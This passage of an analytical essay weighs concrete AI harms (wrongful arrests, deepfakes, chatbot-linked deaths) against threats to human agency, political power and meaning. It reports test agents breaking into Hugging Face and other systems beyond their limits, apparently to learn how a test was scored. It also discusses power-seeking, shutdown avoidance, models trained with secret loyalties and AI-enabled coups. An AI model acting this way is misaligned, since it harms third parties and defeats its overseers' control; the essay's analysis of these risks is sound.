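The experts agreed more about who is exposed. For most risks they rated AI users and other affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, and gave the main responsibility for prevention to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Peter Slattery, a member of the core team, told MIT Sloan that a main purpose of the work was to find out "who needs to do what differently". The panel reached consensus that users were extremely vulnerable to power centralization,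 so the experts expect the people with the most to lose to have little means of preventing it.

### How the scoring shaped the list

The experts scored severity on five levels, using a rubric with ten columns. Each column describes one kind of harm at every level. Four columns cover deaths and injuries, broken infrastructure, damaged property and lost money. The other six cover the environment, harmful content, discrimination, rights, democracy and privacy.

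The rubric covers political agency in its columns on rights and democratic norms, but it has no column for personal autonomy or meaning. Suppose that by 2030 half of all adults let a chatbot choose their job, partner and opinions, and that nobody dies, loses money or is denied a right as a result. An expert who applied the rubric strictly would have to rate this harm as negligible, however bad she thought it was. She could score it higher only by predicting further damage, such as a collapse of democratic institutions.

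The scoring rule makes the gap matter more. According to MIT FutureTech, experts had to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm. A cyberattack could therefore be rated "catastrophic" for any of several types of damage, while a loss of meaning has no way of its own to reach that level.

The rubric had no place for harm to an AI, so Saeri and colleagues left the welfare of AI systems out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. They gave no such warning for loss of agency or devaluation of effort, although the rubric also leaves out much of what those risks are defined to include. They do acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security harms than for gradual social change, which could affect the severity scores.

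"Overreliance and unsafe use" includes emotional dependence on AI, weaker social ties and compromised autonomy. It came eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked it because it is a familiar problem outside their own field, or because they care about something that the rubric does not fully capture. A third possibility is that the experts consider overreliance very likely but not very severe. Asking them to score it again, with a column for autonomy added, would help distinguish these explanations.

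Even for harms that have their own columns, the ranking depends on how the researchers matched severity levels across columns. The match between a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in is doubtful, and so are others. The rubric puts "systematic voter suppression" at the same level as 1 to 99 deaths, and an authoritarian takeover at the same level as anything up to a million deaths. Someone who would accept far more than 99 deaths to prevent systematic voter suppression would conclude that the rubric underrates political harm throughout. Moving lock-in up to the level of 100 million deaths would give power centralization more weight, but only to the extent that experts had lock-in in mind when they called power centralization catastrophic.

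They may have been thinking of money. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, as do a million deaths, which equates one death with $100,000. Two levels down, at "substantial", the thresholds are $1 million and one death. Relative to deaths, the financial threshold is therefore ten times lower for "catastrophic" than for "substantial". The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The relatively low financial threshold may help explain why so many risks passed 10%. It also means that the 12% for environmental harm is not necessarily a 12% chance of mass death.

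Experts' comments on their ratings suggest that countable harms did attract their attention. One expert on discrimination could use a column for unequal treatment, but reasoned largely in lives and dollars, and predicted that it would be hard to keep the cost below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Another asked what to compare the harm with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant. If the only alternative is a blood test that their insurance won't cover, it is unclear whether all the resulting deaths count as harm from the formula.

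Experts also rated severity only in fields where they claimed expertise, so the severity ranking compares answers from different groups. Environmental harm had 34 self-described experts, compared with 80 for power centralization, 127 for loss of human agency and 51 for devaluation of human effort. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from the full list. Power centralization ranked high on both measures, so specialists' worry probably doesn't fully explain its rank.

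The researchers did not ask how tractable each risk was, but comparing the two scenarios gives some indication. Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but from power centralization by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues warn that a large fall might mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it has already begun or that it started high. They also described the mitigations in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies. A funder can use the results as evidence of how large the dangers are, but would still need to find out what additional funding could achieve.

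### What other surveys found

AI researchers gave a similar ranking two years earlier, without a severity rubric. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The share answering "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information and 79% for the manipulation of public opinion. It was 73% both for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality.

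That list included a scenario in which AI does nearly all work and people struggle to find meaning in their lives, but it did not make the top five. This is evidence that the rubric alone does not explain the Delphi result for meaning, because here researchers could rate a loss of meaning directly and still put other harms above it. Threats to political agency, however, ranked high again. The survey is three years old, and its respondents knew more about building AI than about its effects on society.

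Rankings also depend on the time horizon. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders to rate the severity of global risks of every kind, from extreme weather to war. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years but fifth over ten. Misinformation, which had its own entry, came second over two years. Because the Forum grouped almost all other AI harms into one item, its ranking doesn't show whether concrete harms or threats to agency should come first. But the difference between the two time horizons suggests that the Delphi team's five-year limit could have lowered the rank of slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill or influence.

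The public worries more than experts do about some personal harms. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions. But 57% of the public were highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people, compared with 37% of experts, and 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts.

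In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 US adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high. Pew asked those people to explain why in their own words, so their answers were not limited to a preset list of harms. The most common type of answer, given by 27%, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Half of all respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 53% expected it to make them worse at thinking creatively.

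These answers support people who put agency and meaning first, at least as evidence of what Americans care about. They don't show how large those harms will be, or that people would give up protection from fraud or cyberattacks to avoid them. In experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people worried more about AI's immediate harms than about future catastrophes, and a harm to skills can be immediate too.

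### Where the arguments part

Surveys show how people rank AI harms but reveal much less about why they disagree. People might have different facts, forecasts or values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons in episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to 2026. The podcast is a long-running interview series whose guests include many scientists and technology leaders. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

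The researchers sorted premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for premises on which their arguments contradicted each other. If resolving one contradiction would also remove another, they counted only the first as a "root" disagreement.

About 40% of root disagreements about extinction concerned causes and 26% concerned forecasts, while only 11% concerned values. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the most advanced AI can't be permanently controlled, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

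Forecasts alone accounted for almost half of the root disagreements about jobs, and values for 7%. The main issue was whether AI will create new work to replace the old, as earlier technologies did. Some pairs of people did disagree about values. For example, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those it harms.

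Disagreements about human relationships were the exception, with about a third coming from values and only 11% from forecasts. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness and that its makers can measure the improvement. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not contest her measurements. He prefers real human contact and so may not see relief from an artificial partner as the same good, which means more data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement.

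If the pattern holds more widely, evidence could narrow disputes about extinction and jobs, but disputes about meaning would partly remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. However, the sample of arguments about relationships was small (36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions), and the extra weight of values and definitions there was not statistically significant. Speakers also left 43% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. In support of their finding, Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which opposing experts argued about AI risk for months, and whose results also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes.

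They compared optimists with pessimists about the same harm, which differs slightly from the dispute over priorities. Two pessimists can agree that AI will kill people and also leave many people without purpose, but disagree about which to prevent first. Their disagreement could be about values even if all disagreement over the likelihood of extinction is about forecasts. The Delphi panel's figures can't resolve it, because the researchers had already decided how many deaths to set against each political harm, and had left meaning out.

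## Why put concrete harms first?

People who put concrete harms first give several reasons, and someone can accept one without accepting the others. Some point out that the victims exist now and can make demands. Others focus on damage that anyone can count, because counting makes it possible to check whether a remedy worked. Lawyers add that a court can make somebody pay for such damage. Some people also distrust predictions of deeper change because so many have failed.

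### Victims who already exist

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a still from a shop's camera. They held him for about 30 hours. Wrongful arrests come first in the list of harms that opens *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American essay from early 2024 by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. The list also includes deepfake pornography (fake sexual images of real people), defamation, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Bender and Hanna give no totals. They argue that these harms are happening to people, and they call all-powerful machines going rogue a "fantasy".

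Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in facial recognition, made the same case in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). She wrote that harmful existing systems "are more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that exaggerated claims about AI contribute to these harms by encouraging people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

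Putting concrete harms first "because they are real" can mean that the harms are certain, so they count for more in any calculation of expected harm. It can also mean that somebody is already owed something, which isn't yet true of a person who might lose a political freedom in 2040. Williams, for example, had a claim against Detroit, which in 2024 paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a software match alone.

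But Detroit owed Williams redress. The new rule on arrests protects other people, who can't yet be identified, much like the victims of a future harm. So the claims of existing victims are a strong reason to compensate them but a weaker reason to spend a prevention budget on the same kind of harm. A defender of putting concrete harms first could fairly answer that facial recognition will almost certainly have more victims. But that argument relies on probability, and anyone who makes it also has to consider how many people each harm would affect.

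Waiting for victims is also a bad rule for harms that nobody can undo. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two further incidents involving OpenAI, one in May at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Little more than two years after Hanna and Bender's essay, AI systems acting outside their limits had harmed named victims, and anyone who had waited for a victim before preparing for such break-ins would have started only in mid-2026.

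Hugging Face was at least able to discover the attack and tell the public about it, while people who had lost their political freedom might be unable to do either.

Hanna and Bender could reply that the agents were hardly all-powerful, and that a company whose tests spill into other people's computers has been negligent in a familiar way. On this view, the events of 2026 support them, since failures small enough to investigate came first and gave warning of larger ones. This reply works for harms that produce victims early, but less well for Kingsland, where a council could keep approving a chatbot's ordinances for years without anyone having an injury to report.

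### Finding out whether a remedy works

One reason to put concrete harms first is that they are easier to measure, so people can check whether a fix worked. If a city changes its rules on facial recognition, someone can count wrongful arrests before and after. It is much harder to measure how much control people have lost over their lives. AlgorithmWatch examined the safeguards that are supposed to stop language models from spreading misinformation about elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that they did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. A company that improves these safeguards can repeat the test to see whether they now work.

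National or global totals are much less informative. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the pace has risen since. Editors added 101 incidents between August and October 2025, judging by the numbering in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025). They added 108 in the next three months and 148 from May to July 2026, according to the roundups for those periods (Atherton, 2026). These figures show when editors added a case, which can be well after it happened.

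The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that automatically collects cases from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, and by September the monitor listed about 17,000 "incidents and hazards". A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The OECD publishes AI-generated explanations for its labels, and one article was labelled a hazard because it discussed how people might misuse AI for espionage and cyberattacks. Another entry is a study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in simulated environments, where they could not harm anyone. People who quote the 17,000 as a count of harms are therefore including some speculative dangers that they may want to set aside.

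Neither source measures how much damage an incident did. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. Another scam used a deepfake of Guernsey's chief minister to promote a non-existent investment, and its summary in the AI Incident Database mentions no losses. A tally counts each of these frauds as one incident. It also counts San Francisco's 2024 lawsuit against 16 websites accused of making deepfake pornography as one, however many women and girls the sites had targeted.

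Many incidents never reach a database. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The United States has no reliable national count of wrongful arrests like Williams's, partly because police don't always disclose that they used the software. Companies also know about incidents that journalists do not. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI suggests that unclear law may be partly to blame. An AI Incident Reporting Act before the US Congress would require developers to report security breaches and incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising* (2026).

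Even the published totals change over time. TechRound reports that Cybernews, a news site, counted 346 entries for 2025, 179 of them deepfakes. Stanford HAI's figure for the same year is 362. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database keeps adding cases for past years, so figures taken on different dates will differ.

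The 55% rise in recorded incidents in 2025 could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it or that reporters took more interest. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which fits the second and third explanations at least as well as the first. A government that passed a law against deepfakes in 2025 could not tell from these totals whether the law had worked. It would need narrower measures, such as how many deepfake sites still operate or how many schools report cases. Concrete harms are therefore easier to measure, but mainly through small tests like AlgorithmWatch's rather than through the headline totals.

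Relying on counts, like any demand for strong evidence, favours harms that are easy to count, and would give some of Hanna and Bender's own examples lower priority. Stanford HAI says the standardised data needed to track fairness and privacy over time does not exist, so a funder who funded only work on well-measured problems might have to drop much of the work on discrimination.

One answer is to build the missing measures. Researchers can test whether people still perform a task well after AI is taken away, and such tests now supply some of the evidence on loss of skill. Another answer is to use measurability only to settle close choices. If two programmes look equally good, it makes sense to start with the one whose failure would be noticed, because the funder can then stop paying for it and move the money. This advantage matters little when the unmeasured harm might be a thousand times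 larger.

### Someone to hold liable

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states.

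A lawsuit lets one family demand answers from a company without first convincing a legislature or predicting the future of AI. It also gives the company a financial reason to prevent further deaths. AlgorithmWatch argues that the danger of extinction puts no comparable pressure on AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if everyone dies. They can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible while avoiding the cost of harms they are causing now.

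The timing suggests that the Garcia case helped change Character.AI's product, though politicians and regulators were also pressing the company. But the parties settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Bowen Wan's parents, who sued OpenAI later the same year, therefore cannot rely on a verdict from the Garcia case.

Causation is hard to prove even when the harm is obvious. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire people for reporting sexual harassment. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* points out that nobody at City Hall had written those answers. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, expects the problem to get worse as one AI agent splits a task among thousands of others and no human can easily trace who decided what.

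Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes to start from the injury and work back through the human choices that made it possible. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes his five layers:

- the objective that the developer sets for the system;
- training, including the choice of data and feedback;
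- deployment, which covers the intended audience, permissions and safeguards;
- the user's instructions;
- care after release, such as monitoring failures and responding to them.

A court would ask which of these choices contributed to a foreseeable injury, without having to decide whether a machine thinks or deserves legal personhood. In the Wan case, the parents' complaint about which of OpenAI's rules took priority would fall mainly under training. Wan's own repeated questions would fall under the user's layer, and the withdrawal of the older model under care after release. Hilbert holds that a developer who could not predict a particular answer may still be responsible for a known kind of failure. His framework organises existing legal principles, but no court has to follow it.

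Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain borrow from medieval English law on animals to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. MyCity is like a Pomeranian because it does limited damage and has a clear owner, who must fix its mistakes and compensate people. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered is like a fox, low in risk but hard to control. Medieval England also had wolves, which were dangerous and belonged to nobody, and people exterminated them. The comparison is useful partly because it shows that liability cannot help victims when nobody is answerable for the system that harmed them.

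Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, thinks American law already relies too much on punishment after harm has occurred. In Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026), she argues that regulatory systems have to be in place before people need them. Liability deters some harm, since a company that expects to pay for deaths will try to avoid them. But it does little to deter a company that could not pay for the damage, or that expects to have the market to itself before the first court judgment.

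Nobody can sue over some harms. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* notes that AI harms are often systemic and hard to trace, and may still be only a risk when someone wants to sue. A property owner in Kingsland who paid the mistaken $25 fee every year could ask for her money back. But she would struggle to sue over a chatbot's having written the ordinance, because US federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own and usually reject complaints shared by every citizen. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield raised a related problem with Canadian legislators. According to openparliament.ca, she told them that their proposed AI law focused on individual harms, as product safety rules do, and did not address what happens once autonomous agents buy, sell and run websites throughout the economy.

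Liability also depends on independent courts, lawyers willing to take the case and officials who obey the verdict. Williams and Garcia had all of these. Neither would have made much progress under a government that had used AI to make itself impossible to remove. AlgorithmWatch answers that enforcing the law today helps keep such institutions strong, and it wants present decisions about AI to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". That is plausible for courts that learn to handle evidence about AI. It is less clear that hearing cases against chatbot companies would help a court resist a president. Defending lawsuits as a way to protect the courts also makes part of the case for concrete harms an argument for protecting people's political power.

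### The record of forecasts

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By October 2026 economists had seen no major displacement of workers, and most AI-related layoffs had been in the tech industry, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. AlgorithmWatch cites Sam Altman's claim that artificial general intelligence, a system with general cognitive abilities, could arrive in 2025, but by the end of that year there was no agreement that it had.

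Forecasts from large groups of experts have not been much steadier. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the date was 2060.

These examples justify less than people sometimes take from them. Amodei's deadline is not until 2030. The survey's date moved closer, so the later respondents' answers imply that the earlier ones had expected too little change. A bad record is a reason to allow for a wider range of outcomes, including worse ones, and does not show that deep change will be slow or mild. Some predictions also rest on more than guesswork. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, whom AlgorithmWatch criticises, reason from trends that have already lasted for years, and argue that these would have to stop for business to go on as usual.

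AlgorithmWatch makes a better objection, that many forecasters treat AGI as inevitable and ask only how to prepare for it. Governments could promote or prevent it, so whether it comes depends partly on policy. This is a good reason not to treat a forecast as a fact, but it doesn't favour putting concrete harms first. If the future depends on present choices, early work could also improve it.

Judging warnings of disaster by their record has a further problem: anyone around to check the record will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the danger was small or large. In *So, what's the beef with AI?*, Orsi (2026) jokes that people who dismiss predictions of doomsday will be wrong only once, with nobody left to point out the mistake. Orsi does not take talk of extinction within five or ten years very seriously, though he thinks AI could make life dreadful without killing everyone.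 Taken as an argument, his joke also runs into the problem of Pascal's mugging, because cranks could use it to defend their predictions too.

The philosopher David Thorstad avoids the problem by examining the reasons behind a forecast instead of the forecaster's record. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a leading argument for extinction risk. The argument holds that companies will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, that some of these will have the wrong goals, and that such agents will seek power, which helps with almost any goal, until they have disempowered humanity.

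Thorstad accepts that power would be useful to most agents. Money would be useful to him, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish the danger, someone has to show that AI agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds the evidence for this weak. One common example is a simple program that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on nearly all of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused.

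He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who count the goals an agent might have and show that most of them favour keeping options open. Being shut down closes off options, so most such agents would avoid it. In reply, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents will go there and stay. Either developers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a clever agent would recognise the trick and stay out, in which case counting options is a poor way to predict what it will do.

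The GPT-4o test is the weakest part of this argument, because a model can give a decent answer in conversation and still behave badly when working on a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August 2026 that it seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked. This is some evidence that agents will override other people's interests in pursuit of a narrow goal. It falls far short of the evidence Thorstad asks for, because breaking into one company is far less serious than permanently disempowering humanity.

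Thorstad concludes that governments' concern about extinction should be backed by correspondingly strong arguments, and that doubts about distant threats make immediate problems relatively more attractive to work on. Huw Price would put the burden of proof on those who doubt the threat. Even if Thorstad is right, his argument gives only limited support for putting concrete AI harms first. First, the immediate problems he mentions include poverty, global health and climate change, so the money might leave AI altogether. Second, he is arguing about AI that seeks power for itself. A ruler could use obedient AI to control a population, or a city could let a chatbot write its laws, without any AI of that kind, so someone could accept everything Thorstad says and still put human agency first.

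### Unexpected allies

Dealing with actual harms first also appeals to people who want very little new regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* holds that existing laws, agencies and courts can address actual harms and that governments should not regulate for speculative ones. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, wants targeted safeguards against "documented harms" and warns that the nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could produce a confusing patchwork. Hanna and Bender also put actual harms first, but they want policy that confronts the harm of handing authority to automated systems. So people can agree that concrete harms come first and still disagree about how much to do about them.

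Some people who emphasise present harms count threats to agency and meaning among them. An MIT Technology Review essay of October 2026 puts everyday harms first and includes the erosion of people's thinking and relationships. Hanna and Bender include the "disempowerment of the poor" in the damage that automated systems already do. AlgorithmWatch lists emotional manipulation, which threatens users' autonomy, as an immediate risk that research on extinction can crowd out. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) objects to letting one extreme scenario define AI safety and argues for a broader field.

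A harm can be everyday without being concrete. A teenager who slowly loses the habit of working things out for himself suffers an everyday harm, and the argument from present victims applies to him as much as to Williams. But the argument from liability barely applies, because he would find it very difficult to show a court what he had lost.

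## Why put threats to human agency, political power and meaning first?

One argument for putting threats to agency first is that employers, governments and the media have had little choice but to serve ordinary people, because they needed those people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply all of that, ordinary people may lose their influence over these institutions, even if nobody sets out to take it from them.

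### How people could lose influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the economy, the state and culture. It argues that people steer all three partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

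In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies therefore mostly use people's work to make things that people want. A woman can buy coffee every morning because many strangers earn money by growing, shipping and brewing it, and she has the money because someone pays her to work. If AI does her job more cheaply, she loses her wages, and with them her influence over what companies produce.

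States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this gives people leverage. Soldiers may mutiny if the government mistreats the population they come from, and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Strikes also lose force as human labour's share of a country's output falls. At 60%, a general strike stops most of the economy, but at 5%, the government can wait for the strikers to give up.

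The argument about culture begins with how ideas and customs spread from person to person. Many harmful ideas have spread this way, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another.

Competition explains why people might let all this happen. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival, and a state that keeps humans in command of its weapons may fear one that doesn't. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules for human workers, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes automating it more necessary.

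Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to correct a bad economy, or the reverse, often moves the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody starves, but citizens depend on a government that no longer needs money from them. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they read. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

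Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome for each sphere.

| Sphere | People live well but have little influence | People can no longer protect even their basic interests |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Investments or state payments support people, while AI makes most economic decisions | AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
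| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write, explain and carry out the law | Laws become incomprehensible, and the state treats human involvement as a security risk |
| Culture | Human art thrives on the margins, while AI produces most of what people watch and read | Ideas that harm people keep spreading because AI systems sustain them |

The argument assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need them, but there are counterexamples. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy. Votes and courts may therefore be enough to keep institutions serving people where they were already strong before the money arrived. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have working relatives, and that Norway still needs its nurses, soldiers and taxpayers. No country has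 ever run without its people's labour, so historical examples cannot settle the question.

Other critics question the steps that are supposed to lead to disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed most of their workers, those workers would keep their leverage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people permanently. People may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, Kingsland's council let a chatbot draft its data-centre ordinance and was still able to rescind the ordinance.

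### Seizing power on purpose

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Their elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle to coups, because a small group would no longer need thousands of people to obey it.

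Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025) covers three kinds of takeover. Plotters could take control of armed forces that already rely on AI, or a private group could build an AI-controlled force of its own. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on his office. Davidson is particularly concerned about secret loyalties. If someone at an AI company trained a model to secretly serve one person, governments might install copies throughout the army and civil service before anyone noticed.

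A government can outlaw such a coup, investigate suspects and inspect models for hidden loyalties, but gradual disempowerment may have no culprits to pursue. A town manager who accepts a chatbot's draft breaks no law and gains no power, and punishing him would not ease the pressure on the next manager to do the same.

Governments and companies already disagree about whom military AI should obey. In June 2024 Anthropic agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for classified work, subject to restrictions. By 2026, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, told Persuasion, they were in dispute over two of these restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. A company that can refuse such uses is a check on the government, much like the troops in Moscow. But this also gives unelected executives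 a say over national defence, so either side could end up with more power than people should trust it with.

### Passengers in a comfortable car

Ball, who now works on strategic futures at OpenAI, argued against what he calls the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. He thinks many people in the AI industry assume, usually without saying so, that humans will hand their companies and eventually their governments to wiser machines. At best, people would be like passengers in a very nice car, with no control over where it goes. Any work they still did would be "a kind of ritual or play-acting", Ball writes in the version in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The version on OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus*, includes a note that the views are his own.

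Ball finds this future intolerable, but it isn't obvious what is wrong with it. The passengers are safe and rich, and the car may drive better than they would.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that losing human autonomy to AI would be a catastrophe even if the AI were perfectly benevolent. He imagines an AI so capable that anyone who ignored its advice about a job or a partner would end up worse off. People would stop deciding for themselves, and institutions would start to resist human decisions as slow and mistaken. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. In another example, a self-driving car designed to prevent all injuries refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining.

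Krook's main argument is about the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were content, and Krook answers that contentment could not make up for their loss of freedom. But he also cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy, and he concludes that nobody without freedom can be truly happy. This undercuts his argument, because if captives are always miserable, their misery may be enough to explain what is wrong with captivity. To show that agency matters in itself, Krook needs an example of someone who is truly happy without it. The singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule for 13 years, isn't an example either, since she told the court that she wanted her life back.

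The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a cleaner test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether readers would plug themselves into a machine for life if it could give them any experiences they wanted. Many people say no, which suggests that they want to do things, not just feel that they have done them. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they dislike change. If so, people born in Ball's car might not want to leave it, and we could learn little from their satisfaction about whether their grandparents should have got in.

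Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) explains what is wrong with the car even if everyone in it is happy. Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Ball's passengers are in the same position. This is also a practical worry, because people who cannot replace the driver have no protection if it turns out to be bad.

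The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that people who let AI systems choose for them will tend to repeat old patterns, including old prejudices. She compares these systems to mirrors because developers train them on records of what people have already said and done. Vallor also draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that people have to make themselves through their choices. Someone who hands over every hard decision never becomes someone who can make them well, even if the results are good. This argument is stronger for raising a child or judging a criminal case than for choosing a route across town.

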